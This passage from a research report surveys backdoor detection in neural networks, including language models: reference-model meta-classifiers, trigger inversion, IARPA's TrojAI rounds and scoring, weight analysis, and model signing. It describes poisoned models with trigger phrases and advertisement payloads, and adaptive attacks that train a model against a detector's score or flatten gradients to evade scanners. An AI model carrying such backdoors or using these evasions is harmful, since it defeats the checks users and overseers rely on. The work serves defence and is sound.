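In *Universal Litmus Patterns*, Kolouri, Saha and colleagues (2019) developed much the same idea for images. They trained between 1,000 and 2,000 networks for each test and jointly tuned a set of up to ten query images and a simpler classifier. They used ten triggers for the reference models and ten others for the test models. With ten query images, the ROC-AUC was 1.00 on digits and CIFAR-10, 0.90 or 0.96 on road signs depending on the architecture, and 0.92 on Tiny-ImageNet, a harder dataset. With ten images of random noise instead, it was 0.86 on digits and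 at most 0.59 on the other datasets.

Kolouri and colleagues suggest that each tuned image becomes a mixture of many possible triggers, so a poisoned model is likely to react to some part of it. They also report that their method beat Neural Cleanse, but they tested a modified version of Neural Cleanse that was given the trigger's size in advance and did not compare sizes across classes.

### How closely the reference models must match

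Both methods learn from poisoned models that the defender made, and they work only if the attacker's model resembles those, a condition called the reference-model assumption. Some differences matter little. Xu and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 reference models on so little data that accuracy reached only 39%, against 61% for the clean models in the test. Digit models trained on a different collection of handwriting still gave a ROC-AUC of about 0.99. The detector also caught nearly all the digit models poisoned by the 2018 retraining attack, although all its reference models came from poisoned datasets.

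Differences in the trigger can matter more. When Kolouri and colleagues trained on 7-by-7 triggers and tested on 5-by-5 ones, the ROC-AUC on road signs was 0.83, and with the sizes swapped it was 0.80. With matching sizes and the same number of query images, it was 0.88 or 0.96. Xu and colleagues had less trouble with unfamiliar triggers, such as hearts and apples much larger than the patches in training, and scored at least 0.89. A likely reason is that their reference models varied in trigger size and transparency, while Kolouri and colleagues used triggers of one size.

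Detection is also less accurate when the suspect model has an unfamiliar architecture. Xu and colleagues trained reference models with five architectures to tell cats from dogs, then tested on a sixth. The ROC-AUC was between 0.81 and 0.90, with far fewer reference models than in their main tests. Later detectors that read the weights directly can require a closer match. *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (Huster, Lin and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that needs clean and poisoned reference models with the same architecture as the suspect.

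Xu and colleagues also tried training only clean reference models and flagging anything unusual, so that the defender wouldn't have to guess what attackers do. This worked almost perfectly on some electricity-use models but did no better than chance on film reviews and on digits with a faint pattern. Poisoned reference models are therefore important, but they reflect the defender's guesses about the attack. In the main tests, the same researchers made both the reference models and the models to be caught, using at least 5% poison and similar recipes, which a real attacker has no reason to follow.

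An adaptive attacker, who knows the detection method and plans around it, is a greater problem. If the attacker has a copy of the detector, they can add its suspicion score to the error that training tries to reduce:

L_train + λ · L_mal

L_train covers the ordinary task and the backdoor, L_mal is the detector's score, and λ sets the balance between them. Xu and colleagues found that a model trained this way always evaded the detector, with almost no loss of accuracy or attack success. Kolouri and colleagues' detector failed in the same way. The evasive models' answers still differed from those of clean models, however, so a better classifier might have caught them.

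As a remedy, Xu and colleagues give the classifier random weights, keep them secret and tune only the queries. Because the weights are secret, the attacker has to practise against a detector of their own. Under this attack, the secret classifier's ROC-AUC ranged from 0.76 to 0.97 and averaged 0.89. The simulated attacker practised against only one such detector, and an attacker who used many might do better.

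Reference models also take much longer to train when the suspect model is larger. A digit model trains in 12 seconds, but if each copy of the code assistant took an hour to fine-tune, 4,096 copies would take 171 days on one machine. Xu and colleagues got good results on digits with as few as 256 reference models. Fine-tuning that many copies of the assistant would still take almost 11 days, and the result would apply only to similar assistants.

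### Why text is harder

Trigger inversion on images depends on small adjustments. A program can make a pixel 1% brighter and measure whether the model becomes more likely to predict the target class. It cannot adjust text this way, because there is no word 1% of the way from "harbour" to "release".

Xu and colleagues faced this problem when tuning queries for film reviews. A language model first converts each word into a list of numbers, called an embedding, whose values can change gradually. The researchers therefore tuned embeddings instead of words and fed them directly into the model, which requires access to its first layer. This is acceptable for a query, but the embeddings produced by trigger inversion may not correspond to any real word.

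Trying every possible trigger soon becomes impractical as the number of words in it grows. BERT, a widely used language model from 2018, has a vocabulary of 30,522 words and word pieces, which allows about 28 trillion sequences of three. The inspector also does not know the trigger's length and has to choose how many words to look for, whereas the mask in an image search can grow or shrink gradually.

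Neural Cleanse runs one search per class, so it depends on a short list of possible outputs. A model that sorts reviews into positive and negative at least has such a list. Longer lists are a problem even for image models. When a model locates and names several objects in a scene, the attacker may have targeted any combination of object and label. Reese and colleagues report that Neural Cleanse and similar scanners took about 50 hours per such model on average.

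A model that writes text has no list of classes. With BERT's vocabulary, there are more than 10⁴⁴ possible replies of ten word pieces, and the attacker may have chosen any of them, so the inspector has to search for the trigger and the reply together. Reese and colleagues describe a test of search methods on 125 language models. Five older methods, adapted to search for both, had an average ROC-AUC of 0.61, while a later scanner designed for such models reached 0.98.

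Finding an input that produces a particular reply would not prove that a chatbot has a backdoor, because a clean chatbot can produce almost any reply if the prompt contains it. The inspector would need to show that the input is unusually short or unrelated to the reply, and there are no other classes to compare it with to establish what is normal. The code assistant's master password could appear in login pages written in many different ways, so a search for one exact page could miss the backdoor.

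## How the TrojAI programme tested detectors, 2019 to 2025

The researchers who invented the first detectors tested them on models they had poisoned themselves, sometimes only a handful. In IARPA's TrojAI programme, some teams wrote detectors while others made the test models and kept many of them hidden. Reese and colleagues count 19,264 models across the programme, about half of them poisoned.

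IARPA announced TrojAI in December 2018, according to Biometric Update's *IARPA Expands Research on Protecting AI Systems from Tampering* (2019). It briefed researchers at a proposers' day on 26 February 2019. The call for bids, the U.S. Army Research Office's *Broad Agency Announcement for TrojAI* (2019), followed on 2 May. IARPA planned two years of work, which began in 2020, but in 2022 it added a second phase that covered more kinds of AI. The second phase also covered removing backdoors, because throwing away an expensive model is often impractical. The teams writing detectors finished in December 2024, as SIGNAL Media's *Intelligence Community AI Cybersecurity Program Achieves ‘Massive Scientific Impact’* reported, and the evaluators continued into 2025.

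IARPA's *TrojAI* page names four main contractors, or "performers": the chip designer Arm, the International Computer Science Institute, Peraton and SRI International. Purdue, UC San Diego and other universities supplied many of the researchers. NIST ran the test server and the public leaderboard. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL), Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute and Sandia National Laboratories helped build the models and analyse the detectors. Anyone else could enter a detector, though Reese and colleagues had hoped for more contact with outside researchers than they got.

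### Why the programme left out the data

The Army Research Office gave practical reasons for concentrating on finished models. Some datasets contain a billion examples from the public, which nobody can realistically clean or monitor. A backdoor in a published model can survive further training by developers. Someone could also alter a model while a vendor stores it or sends it to the customer. The programme therefore began at the point where the user has the complete model and must decide whether to deploy it.

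The rules barred detectors from using the training data or training logs, and from comparing the model with a copy known to be good. They also barred human judgement during the test and brute-force searches through every possible trigger. The call for bids cites spectral signatures and activation clustering, but rules them out because they need the training data. It describes pixel-level searches like Neural Cleanse as relevant but too narrow, since they look for a trigger at fixed pixels. IARPA wanted detectors that could also find triggers like a yellow square stuck to a stop sign, whose position and angle change from one photograph to the next.

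A detector could still read the weights and run the model on inputs of its own. The Army Research Office described the software to be inspected as "divorced of software metadata or history", so TrojAI tested whether detectors could find poisoning in a model without any record of its provenance.

### One round, step by step

The programme ran as a series of rounds, each with its own models and triggers. The first opened in June 2020 and used road signs, as BadNets had. It worked as follows, according to the call for bids, Reese and colleagues, and two of the evaluators' own pages, NIST's *image-classification-jun2020* and NIST's *Submission*:

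1. NIST trained 1,200 models to tell five invented road signs apart, and poisoned half of them. It pasted the signs onto street scenes and varied the weather, the viewing angle and the position. The trigger was a polygon of a single colour with 3 to 12 sides, covering between about 2% and 24% of the sign. It made the model give the attacker's answer whichever sign it was on. NIST admitted only models that classified more than 99% of ordinary pictures correctly.
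2. NIST published 1,000 of the models and labelled each as clean or poisoned. It kept 100 as a hidden test set and another 100, the holdout set, in reserve.
3. Each team wrote a detector and packed it into a container, a file that holds a program together with everything it needs to run. The team then uploaded the container to NIST.
4. NIST's server ran the detector on the hidden test models, one at a time, on a machine with no network connection. The detector had 100 clean example pictures for each sign. It had to output a single number, the probability that the model was poisoned, and NIST entered 0.5 if no number appeared. NIST also suppressed the program's logs, which could otherwise have carried information about the hidden models back to the team.
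5. The server posted the detector's average score on the leaderboard. Teams could try again roughly every 12 hours.
6. Once teams had reached the target score, NIST ran the successful detectors on the holdout set.

The last step matters because a team that submits often can use its changing scores to gradually fit its detector to the hidden models without ever seeing them. In August 2020, NIST's team ran five successful submissions on the holdout set, and two missed the target (*TrojAI Round 1 Completion*). This is weak evidence of overfitting because, with only 100 models, the margin of error was about 0.12 either way, enough to explain both misses.

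A software bug also left four of the published models and two of the test models without a trigger, although NIST had labelled them poisoned. If 50 of the 100 test models were labelled poisoned, even a perfect detector would average a ROC-AUC of only 0.98.

NIST trained many more models than it used. Reese and colleagues count 28,235 left over from ten of the rounds. According to NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* record of the leftover models, some were spares and others failed the admission rules, which covered both accuracy and attack success rate. A backdoor that rarely works would make a poor test, because a detector that called the model clean would be nearly right.

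### From road signs to language models

| Kind of AI | First round | Models | Example of a trigger and its effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification | June 2020 | 6,790 | A coloured polygon makes the model misread a road sign |
| Text analysis | March 2021 | 6,882 | The word "cromulent" changes whether the model judges a text positive or negative |
| Object detection | July 2022 | 918 | A patch on a zebra makes the model overlook that zebra |
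| Cybersecurity | December 2022 | 2,568 | Certain document properties make a malicious PDF pass as harmless |
| Reinforcement learning | July 2023 | 1,912 | A change in what a game-playing agent sees makes it walk into lava |
| Large language models | April 2024 | Under 200 | A phrase makes the model give a fixed reply |

The image triggers soon became more complicated. Some worked only on one type of sign, in one position or in one colour. To teach a model such a condition, the evaluators also trained it on pictures where the trigger was on the wrong sign and the label was correct. Other triggers changed the colours of the whole picture, as an Instagram filter does, which makes them difficult to find with any method that searches for a small patch.

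A text trigger can affect a model's answer because of what it means. The word "dreadful", for example, would make a clean model judge a review negative. For the first text round, NIST therefore tested each trigger on 100 clean models to check that it was neutral, according to its *nlp-sentiment-classification-mar2021*. The triggers were single characters, words, or phrases such as "I watched an 8D movie."

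In reinforcement learning, a model learns by trial and error from rewards rather than from a fixed dataset, so the evaluators poisoned the rewards. In LavaWorld, an agent normally earns a reward for crossing a grid to a green square without touching lava. When the trigger was present, the evaluators rewarded it for stepping into the lava. The first trigger distorted the agent's view, which a real attacker could do only by tampering with the signal from its sensors. The next round used a cross of five lava squares, a rare pattern that can occur in the game by chance.

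NIST ran the first round on large language models, *llm-pretrain-apr2024*, in April 2024. The models were fine-tunes of Llama 2, a Meta language model with 7 billion weights. Half were full fine-tunes and half were LoRA adapters. The hidden test set had only 12 models, half of them poisoned, and detectors had 30 minutes for each. NIST published only two labelled models, both poisoned, and referred teams to Hugging Face for clean ones. It set no public pass mark for accuracy, though it had set one for the road signs. For each published model, it supplied results on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and statistics on how well the trigger worked.

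These triggers were phrases that the model had learned to complete or answer word for word, and they were easy to find. One was "mercury laboratory thermometer". After fine-tuning, a model given "mercury" always continued with "laboratory thermometer", so a detector needed only the first word. For an October 2024 round, the evaluators kept fixed trigger phrases but made the payload less predictable. One backdoored model answered the user's question correctly and then advertised a fictional product related to the question. It also invented advertisements that were not in its training data.

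Teams had fewer and fewer labelled models to learn from, partly because the evaluators wanted detectors that could adapt to a new kind of model from one or two examples instead of a thousand. Cost must have been another reason, since language models made up about 1% of the programme's models but a quarter of its stored data.

### Cross-entropy and ROC-AUC

The original measure was cross-entropy, which scores the probability that a detector reports. Let p be the reported probability that a model is poisoned, and let y be 1 if it really is poisoned and 0 if it is clean. The score for that model is:

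−[y · ln p + (1 − y) · ln(1 − p)]

Lower scores are better: perfect answers score 0, and answering 0.5 every time scores 0.693. The target for each round was half the score from guessing, which meant a score below 0.347 for sets in which half the models were poisoned. A detector that reports a 0.9 probability of poisoning for a clean model scores 2.3 on that model, and one that reports 1.0 scores infinity.

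Suppose two detectors examine the same three poisoned and three clean models:

| | Answers for the poisoned models | Answers for the clean models | Cross-entropy | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.51 | 1.00 |
| Detector B | 0.95, 0.95, 0.4 | 0.05, 0.05, 0.55 | 0.32 | 0.89 |

With a threshold of 0.5, Detector A classifies all six models correctly but misses the target because its probabilities are too close to 0.5. Detector B meets the target even though it misclassifies two models.

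Reese and colleagues report that in the early rounds, detectors' probabilities were often on the correct side of 0.5 but badly calibrated, so teams spent much of their time adjusting them. Teams also learned to keep their answers away from 0 and 1 to avoid the huge penalties for confident wrong answers. The programme eventually made ROC-AUC its main measure because it depends only on how a detector ranks the models.

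The change made sense for comparing detectors, but it made the results less useful to a company with one downloaded model and nothing to rank it against. The company needs either a probability it can trust or a threshold for flagging the model, and a detector can have a ROC-AUC of 1.0 without providing either.

Removing backdoors required another measure, which the programme called fidelity. NIST gave a team's software a hidden model to repair, then compared the attack success rate (A) and the accuracy on ordinary inputs (C) before and after:

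fidelity = (A_before − A_after) / A_before × C_after / C_before

If a repair cuts the attack success rate from 95% to 19% and accuracy from 90% to 81%, its fidelity is 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72. For language models, the MMLU score replaced accuracy, and as a result the measure overrates repairs that ruin the model. MMLU questions have four options, so a ruined model that guesses still scores about 25%. If the model scored 60% before the repair and its backdoor no longer works, the repair's fidelity is 25/60, or 0.42.

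### Poison made by the evaluators

Hidden models, a holdout set and a ban on human help make TrojAI's scores much more trustworthy than those developers report for their own detectors. But the scores apply only to a particular kind of poison. NIST warns on its *Results* page that a leaderboard score describes performance on one dataset, not a detector's general quality.

NIST made the published and hidden models for a round by the same process, and the organisers told teams in advance what general kind of trigger to expect. This ensured that the reference-model assumption held, at least in rounds with plenty of labelled models. A real attacker does not give defenders a thousand labelled models, and might choose a kind of trigger that the programme never tried. All the programme's text triggers were characters, words or phrases inserted into the input, so it did not test whether detectors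 could find a backdoor that responds to a writing style.

To make a round on Android malware scanners difficult, the evaluators tried existing detection methods on their own poisoned models while preparing it. The best method had a ROC-AUC of 0.87 overall but only 0.62 against one of the attacks. An adaptive attacker would still be harder on a detector, because they could train a model against the submitted software until it no longer flagged the model. Xu and colleagues had already shown that this works well. In 2019, the Army Research Office had ruled developing new evasive attacks out of scope, although the evaluators could use any that other researchers published.

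The clean models were also unusual, because the evaluators chose accurate ones and trained them to resist adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a model that nobody has poisoned. Detectors raised false alarms over such inputs and over ordinary classification errors throughout the programme, and the evaluators were trying to reduce both problems. Their choices made it easier to tell whether a detector had found a planted backdoor, but hobbyists' models on Hugging Face have not gone through the same selection, so detectors could raise more false alarms on them.

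Poisoned models were also far more common in the programme than they are likely to be in practice. The 2019 plan included stages with only 2% of models poisoned, but over the whole programme about half were. Suppose a detector catches 90% of poisoned models and wrongly flags 2% of clean ones. If half of all models are poisoned, 98% of its alarms are correct. That falls to 48% if 2% of models are poisoned, and to 4% if 1 in 1,000 are.

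For language models, the small number of tests is a further problem. With six poisoned and six clean models, a detector that guesses at random has about a 9% chance of a ROC-AUC of 0.75 or better, and a team that submits several versions is more likely to reach that score by chance. The October 2024 detection round was larger, with 136 hidden models, but neither round had a holdout set to check whether a high score was due to chance.

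## What TrojAI's detectors achieved and where they failed

By the end of the TrojAI programme, its teams had settled on weight analysis and trigger inversion as the two main ways to find a backdoor in a finished model. Weight analysis examines the statistics of a model's weights, without running the model on any input. It is much faster than trigger inversion, which Neural Cleanse introduced, and requires no knowledge of what the inputs mean. But Reese and colleagues consider trigger inversion arguably more successful, especially in later rounds with larger models.

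### Weight analysis with a linear classifier

Huster and colleagues, most of them at the TrojAI contractor Peraton, tested whether poisoned image models from the September 2022 round had larger weights than clean ones, since a backdoored model has to react strongly to a small trigger. The average size of the weights did not separate the two groups at all. A classifier that received the size of each block of weights separately was right 64% of the time, so poisoning had left some trace.

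They therefore built a detector that learns the trace from reference models with the suspect's architecture. It works as follows:

1. Subtract the weights of a common starting model, usually the public model from which all the others were fine-tuned. What remains is the change that fine-tuning made.
2. Divide each block of weights by its standard deviation, so that all blocks are on the same scale.
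3. If the models started from random weights, sort the numbers within each block from smallest to largest.
4. Train a small classifier on each block alone, and keep the 25 blocks that best separate clean models from poisoned ones.
5. Within those blocks, measure how well each weight separates the models by itself, and keep the best 1,000. A weight that is reliably lower in poisoned models is as useful as one that is reliably higher.
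6. Fit a linear model to the 1,000 remaining weights.

The linear model multiplies each weight wᵢ by a coefficient cᵢ, adds up the results and converts the total to a probability that the suspect is poisoned:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(c₁w₁ + c₂w₂ + … + c₁₀₀₀w₁₀₀₀ + b))

Training sets the coefficients and the constant b.

Subtracting the same numbers from every model helps because of the division in step 2. A fine-tuned model inherits most of its weights from the base model, so without the subtraction the standard deviation would mainly describe the base model. Without the division, the subtraction would make no difference to a linear classifier. Leaving out the subtraction lowered the ROC-AUC from 0.97 to 0.90 in a question-answering round.

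Sorting the weights removes differences between models that come only from the order of their neurons. Neurons are the units that make up a layer. Each has its own weights, and training leaves them in an arbitrary order. Suppose one model has a neuron with weights 0.2 and −0.5, followed by one with weights 0.9 and 0.1, and another model has the same two neurons in the opposite order. A classifier that compares weights by position would treat the two layers as very different, but after sorting, both become −0.5, 0.1, 0.2, 0.9.

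The table shows the ROC-AUC on NIST's hidden models, without sorting.

| Round | Linear classifier | Best competing detector |
|---|---|---|
| Object detection, August 2022 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Image classification, September 2022 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| Object detection, February 2023 | 0.52 | 0.93 |
| LavaWorld game, July 2023 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Question answering, August 2023 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Randomised LavaWorld, August 2023 | 0.89 | 1.00 |

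These are strong results for such a simple method, especially since the competing teams generally tailored their detectors to each round and Huster and colleagues did not.

Sorting would have lowered the question-answering result from 0.97 to 0.81. Fine-tunes of one base model probably keep their neurons in much the same order, so sorting throws away useful information about position. Sorting helped in a separate competition, the 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge, whose models all started from random weights. It raised the ROC-AUC from 0.54 to 0.87 on handwritten digits and from 0.44 to 0.90 on road signs.

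The failure in February 2023 shows how much the method depends on its reference models. The hidden models in that round differed from the published ones in both their data and their triggers, and the detector did no better than chance. An unfamiliar trigger alone does not always make the detector fail. When Huster and colleagues trained their detector on small clothing classifiers with one trigger and tested it on classifiers with another, the ROC-AUC was between 0.83 and 1.00 with sorting.

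It also generally needs about 50 reference models per architecture. A January 2022 round on text supplied only about 23 for each combination of task and architecture, and many of the resulting classifiers did poorly. After Huster and colleagues added more models to the training set, the average ROC-AUC was still only 0.77.

A team at the International Computer Science Institute used simpler statistics, such as the minimum, maximum and average of each block, and reached a ROC-AUC of 0.99 in two of the three malware rounds it reported. But when the team varied the size of the model and kept the dataset and trigger the same, detection became less accurate as the models grew. A large model doing an easy task has many weights it barely needs, so training can spread a backdoor across them in small changes, whereas a small model has to change fewer weights by larger amounts. The comparison is confounded,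 however, because larger models also give the detector more features, and it then needs more reference models to avoid learning coincidences.

Even when weight analysis correctly flags a poisoned model, it provides little evidence, because it gives a probability of poisoning but no trigger that an inspector could type in to see the backdoor work.

### Trigger inversion for text and for objects

Trigger inversion can provide that evidence, but it relies on small adjustments that can be made to pixels but not to words. A team from Purdue and the University of Massachusetts developed a scanner called PICCOLO that overcomes this problem.

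PICCOLO represents an unknown trigger word as a list of probabilities, one for every word in the vocabulary. It rewrites the first stage of the model to accept this list in place of a single word. It then inserts the unknown word into ordinary sentences, such as positive film reviews, and gradually adjusts the probabilities until the model classifies the reviews as negative. The list might start as an even mixture and end as 70% "cromulent", 10% "crucial" and small amounts of everything else. The words with the highest probabilities are the suspected triggers.

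These words often fail to set off the backdoor, because the real trigger may be a longer phrase of unknown length. PICCOLO therefore flags a model if its decisions depend unusually strongly on the presence of any suspect word, without trying to recover the exact trigger. The team tested it on 3,839 models, about half of them poisoned, and reported a ROC-AUC of around 0.9. It ranked first in the April and May 2021 rounds.

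This kind of search can get stuck on a mixture that doesn't correspond to any real word. The same group's next scanner, DBS, starts by allowing broad mixtures and gradually forces the search towards single words. The triggers it found helped repair models, reducing the attack success rate from 98.7% to 5.8%.

Researchers outside the programme have found cases where these scanners fail. *LMSanitator* (2023) reports that PICCOLO barely worked on backdoors planted in a language model before the model was adapted to a particular task. According to *CLIBE* (2024), PICCOLO's success against triggers based on sentence structure depends heavily on which clean sentences the inspector uses. A word search can find the stock phrases that come with some sentence structures, but a trigger based on writing style has no such phrase. In tests in *CSO-LLM* (2026), PICCOLO scored at most 6 out of 30 at recovering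 triggers from Qwen3 and Flan-T5 language models. The test is harsh for a scanner that looks only for likely words, but the result means an inspector should not expect to recover the attacker's phrase.

The Purdue group built ODSCAN for models that locate objects in a scene. It drops unpromising combinations of object, location and label early, which cuts the time per model from about 50 hours to a few hundred seconds. ODSCAN scored 0.93 in the February 2023 round, where the linear classifier failed. However, it searches only for polygons, the shape of TrojAI's patches, so it might not work as well against an attacker who uses other shapes.

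The best trigger-inversion detector had a ROC-AUC between 0.91 and 0.96 in eleven of twelve rounds on images and text from June 2020 to February 2023, and 0.86 in the other. An adaptive attacker could lower these scores considerably. Trigger inversion searches for a trigger by following gradual improvements towards it, and a TrojAI team at Indiana University showed that an attacker can train a model so that there are fewer improvements to follow. Their attack, GRASP, makes the model respond only to a nearly exact trigger, so the search's results improve little until it has almost found the trigger.

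### Comparing a suspect with its students

Most of these detectors learned from labelled models, which someone checking a single downloaded model does not have. Late in the programme, teams looked for methods that needed few or no reference models. Reese and colleagues name one of these as among the most successful. It uses distillation, which means training a new model to imitate the outputs of an existing one.

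The inspector trains several student models to imitate the suspect model, their teacher. A statistical test then compares the models using L1 norms, which are sums of absolute values. A poisoned teacher differs from its students in ways that a clean teacher does not, probably because the students learn from ordinary inputs without the trigger and so have no chance to copy the teacher's response to it.

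This method replaces a collection of reference models with student models that the inspector trains to imitate the suspect. Every suspect needs its own set of students. Training several students takes little compute when the suspect is a small image classifier, but for a large language model it could take far more than the fine-tune under inspection.

### Perfect scores and weak backdoors

In the April 2024 round on large language models, the best detectors from four teams each had a ROC-AUC of 1.0. Luck is unlikely to explain this, even with only 12 hidden models, since a detector that ranked six poisoned and six clean models at random would get a perfect score about once in 924 attempts. But the evaluators had included only poisoned models whose triggers all worked more than 95% of the time.

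An attacker may not need a trigger that works 95% of the time. If a trigger works 20% of the time and the attacker can try it ten times, it has an 89% chance of working at least once. A weaker backdoor can also require fewer poisoned examples. Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute therefore ran the four perfect detectors on 12 models that NIST had trained but left out of the round because none of their triggers reached 95%. The results varied widely, and the worst detector did roughly no better than chance.

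The same institute found a much smaller effect in the August 2023 round on question answering. It tested every detector submitted up to March 2024 on poisoned models whose backdoors were too weak for the round, which required an effectiveness of at least 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1. These backdoors mostly scored between 0.1 and 0.4, but the detectors' median drop in ROC-AUC was less than 0.05.

The detectors' methods may explain the difference. At least two of the four perfect detectors in the language-model round looked for text that the model produced with suspiciously high certainty. A model that has learned the attacker's reply only weakly may not show that certainty. With so few models, the result is better evidence that a perfect score can drop sharply than of how often it would.

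Strong backdoors could be hard to find too. In the October 2024 round, where a payload could be an advertisement that varied with the user's question, every detector that Reese and colleagues plotted had a ROC-AUC below 0.6 and a cross-entropy above 1.0. Giving every model a 0.5 probability of having a backdoor would have produced a lower cross-entropy.

The evaluators also studied language models with probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's activations. A probe could detect when a backdoor was active, often most clearly in the early to middle layers. How well it worked depended on how the evaluators had inserted the attacker's reply into the training data. Because a probe learns from examples of the backdoor at work, it helps researchers study a known backdoor but doesn't show an inspector where to look for an unknown one.

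### Overfitting to a round

A detector overfits when it learns peculiarities of its training models that do not occur in other models. In the February 2021 image round, several early submissions from one team did very well on the published models and poorly on the hidden ones. The team's next version did worse on the published models and better on the hidden ones, which suggests it relied less on such peculiarities. Scores on the hidden test set were not much better than on the holdout set, so NIST found no sign that teams had learned the test set through repeated submissions.

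Detectors' specialisation in a single round was harder to fix. NIST tested detectors from the August 2020, December 2020 and February 2021 rounds on models from the other rounds. A detector from Arm and UC San Diego did well in the December round it was built for and poorly in the other two. Purdue's team improved with practice, and its February 2021 detectors also did well on the August models and reasonably well on the December ones. All three rounds used image classifiers, so even Purdue's results are weak evidence about whether a detector would work on another kind of AI.

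Some teams also tailored their answers to the scoring rule. In the December 2022 malware round, one submission gave every model a probability of either 0 or 0.92 and had the round's best cross-entropy, 0.147. Another submission from the same team ranked the models better, with a ROC-AUC of 0.992 against 0.958, but its cross-entropy was worse, at 0.244.

### Sensitivity to training settings and triggers

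NIST also examined which properties of a model made detectors more likely to misjudge it. The architecture and the source of the training data often made little difference. Ordinary training settings mattered more, including the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights, and the number of epochs, or passes through the training data.

In the August 2022 object-detection round, the better detectors correctly classified 94% of models trained for fewer than four epochs, but only 75% of those trained for longer. They correctly classified 85% of models trained with higher learning rates and 68% of those trained with the lowest. But in the September 2022 image round, higher learning rates made detection slightly less accurate, and in the January 2022 text round, models trained for fewer epochs were harder to classify.

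The type of trigger could matter even more. In that January round, detectors correctly classified only 32% of models with one kind of phrase trigger, against 86% of the rest. In the May 2021 round, they correctly classified 47% of models with one single-word trigger, against 90% of the rest. In September 2022, filters that changed a whole picture were easier to detect than small patches, although filters might seem the subtler attack.

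These comparisons cannot establish causes, because the evaluators did not vary each setting separately. In the February 2021 round, the settings NIST studied allowed about 900 million combinations, but NIST had about 300 models to analyse. Still, the attacker chooses the trigger, the learning rate and the length of training, and can try many combinations before publishing a model.

### Natural trojans

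Natural trojans, like the tennis ball in ImageNet models, can arise when a model learns a shortcut from ordinary data. If nearly every training picture of a cow shows it on grass, the model may use the grass to recognise cows. Trigger inversion could then find a patch of grass texture that makes the model label other animals as cows, and raise a false alarm.

Natural patches and planted triggers can be hard to tell apart by success rate. In object-detection models, natural patches could succeed more than 50% of the time, while ODSCAN's reconstructions of the planted triggers in poisoned models often succeeded only 50% to 70% of the time.

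The Purdue group's Ex-Ray method tries to separate injected triggers from natural ones by checking whether a trigger imitates a real difference between two classes. In the group's example, Alex and Brian differ only in their noses, so swapping the noses in their pictures swaps their identities. If a scanner finds a trigger that makes the model mistake Alex for Brian, and the trigger affects the same features as Brian's nose, it is probably natural.

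Ex-Ray checks whether a suspected trigger is just a natural difference between two classes. It finds the smallest set of neurons whose activations can be swapped between the classes to swap the model's answers. It then finds the neurons that account for the suspected trigger's effect, and dismisses the trigger if the two sets largely coincide. Adding Ex-Ray improved the accuracy of Neural Cleanse by 25%, and that of another scanner, ABS, by 17% to 41%. An attacker might be able to evade Ex-Ray by choosing a trigger that resembles the target class.

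Reese and colleagues are inconsistent about how far the programme solved this problem. They write at one point that TrojAI overcame it with statistical techniques and deliberate tests for natural weaknesses, but elsewhere they call false positives a persistent challenge and list reliable ways of recognising natural trojans as future work. The second description fits the evidence better. Scanners like Ex-Ray reduced false alarms, but natural trojans were still common in models that had not been trained to resist adversarial examples, such as those in the August 2020 round.

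A natural trojan is still worth finding when deciding whether to deploy a model, because an attacker can use it, but it is misleading evidence of tampering.

### The programme's own verdict

Reese and colleagues conclude that weight analysis becomes much less effective on large, complex models. They also report that a technique developed for one kind of AI often fails on another, and that adapting one took significant work even when the general approach stayed the same. The linear classifier is a partial exception. The same procedure worked on images, text and games, but the classifier had to be trained on new reference models each time.

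When the evaluators combined the best submission from each team, the result had a lower cross-entropy than the best single detector in ten of the first eleven rounds. In the April 2021 text round, for example, cross-entropy fell from 0.256 to 0.146. Different methods evidently miss different models. However, the evaluators needed labelled models to learn how to combine the detectors' outputs, and the benefit on holdout models varied.

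Removing backdoors from language models was also difficult. On a leaderboard from late 2024, the best repair had a fidelity score of 0.52 out of 1.0. Two other entries reduced the models' MMLU scores to chance but still received fidelity scores of 0.22 and 0.30.

The final report nevertheless says that TrojAI "proved the capabilities of these tools to assist in securing AI systems". That is a fair description of the results when teams had dozens or hundreds of labelled models much like the suspect. The claim is hard to extend to current language models, for which the same report calls traditional detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible". The programme did not cover models with more than seven billion weights, advanced reasoning models, or agents that carry out tasks on their own. Even a backdoored code assistant small enough for the programme to cover would be more like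 the October 2024 models, whose payload changes from one request to the next, than the April ones, whose replies are fixed.

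## Records and proofs of training, from 2021

The TrojAI evaluators gave detectors no information about how each model was trained. Developers can instead document the training and give other people a way to check the record. The simplest record is a signature on the finished files, and the most demanding is a mathematical proof of every training step.

### Hashes and digital signatures

To sign a model, a publisher first computes a hash of each file. SHA-256, a common method, turns a file of any size into 256 bits, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. The publisher then uses a private key, a long secret number, to compute a signature from the hashes. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, but only someone with the private key can make it.

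A downloaded model usually consists of several files, including the weights, the settings and the tokenizer, which splits text into pieces for the model. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), recommends signing a manifest, which is a single list of all the files' hashes. The user checks the manifest's signature, recomputes each file's hash and compares it with the list.

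In June 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) turned this scheme into a standard, which Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025) describe in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*. Publishers can sign with their own keys or through a service called Sigstore. With Sigstore, the signer logs in through an existing account and receives a short-lived certificate, so there is no permanent key to steal. *Sentry* (2025) explains that Sigstore also keeps a log of identities and signatures, which users consult when they check a file.

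A valid signature shows who signed the files and that nobody has changed them since, but not that the training was clean. CoSAI recommends signing as soon as training ends, because an insider could alter the model before publication. Even a model signed then will already have learned from any poisoned data in its training set.

CoSAI answers that signatures make publishers accountable. Users decide whose claims to trust, and they trust a signer less after a false claim. This deters a company with a reputation, but an attacker can sign the backdoored code assistant from a new account and abandon the account later.

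If a publisher signs only the weights, an attacker can still alter the templates that wrap text around a user's request, as *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) demonstrates. A signature over the whole release would stop that attack if the user checked it each time the model ran, but publishers on open model sites rarely sign everything.

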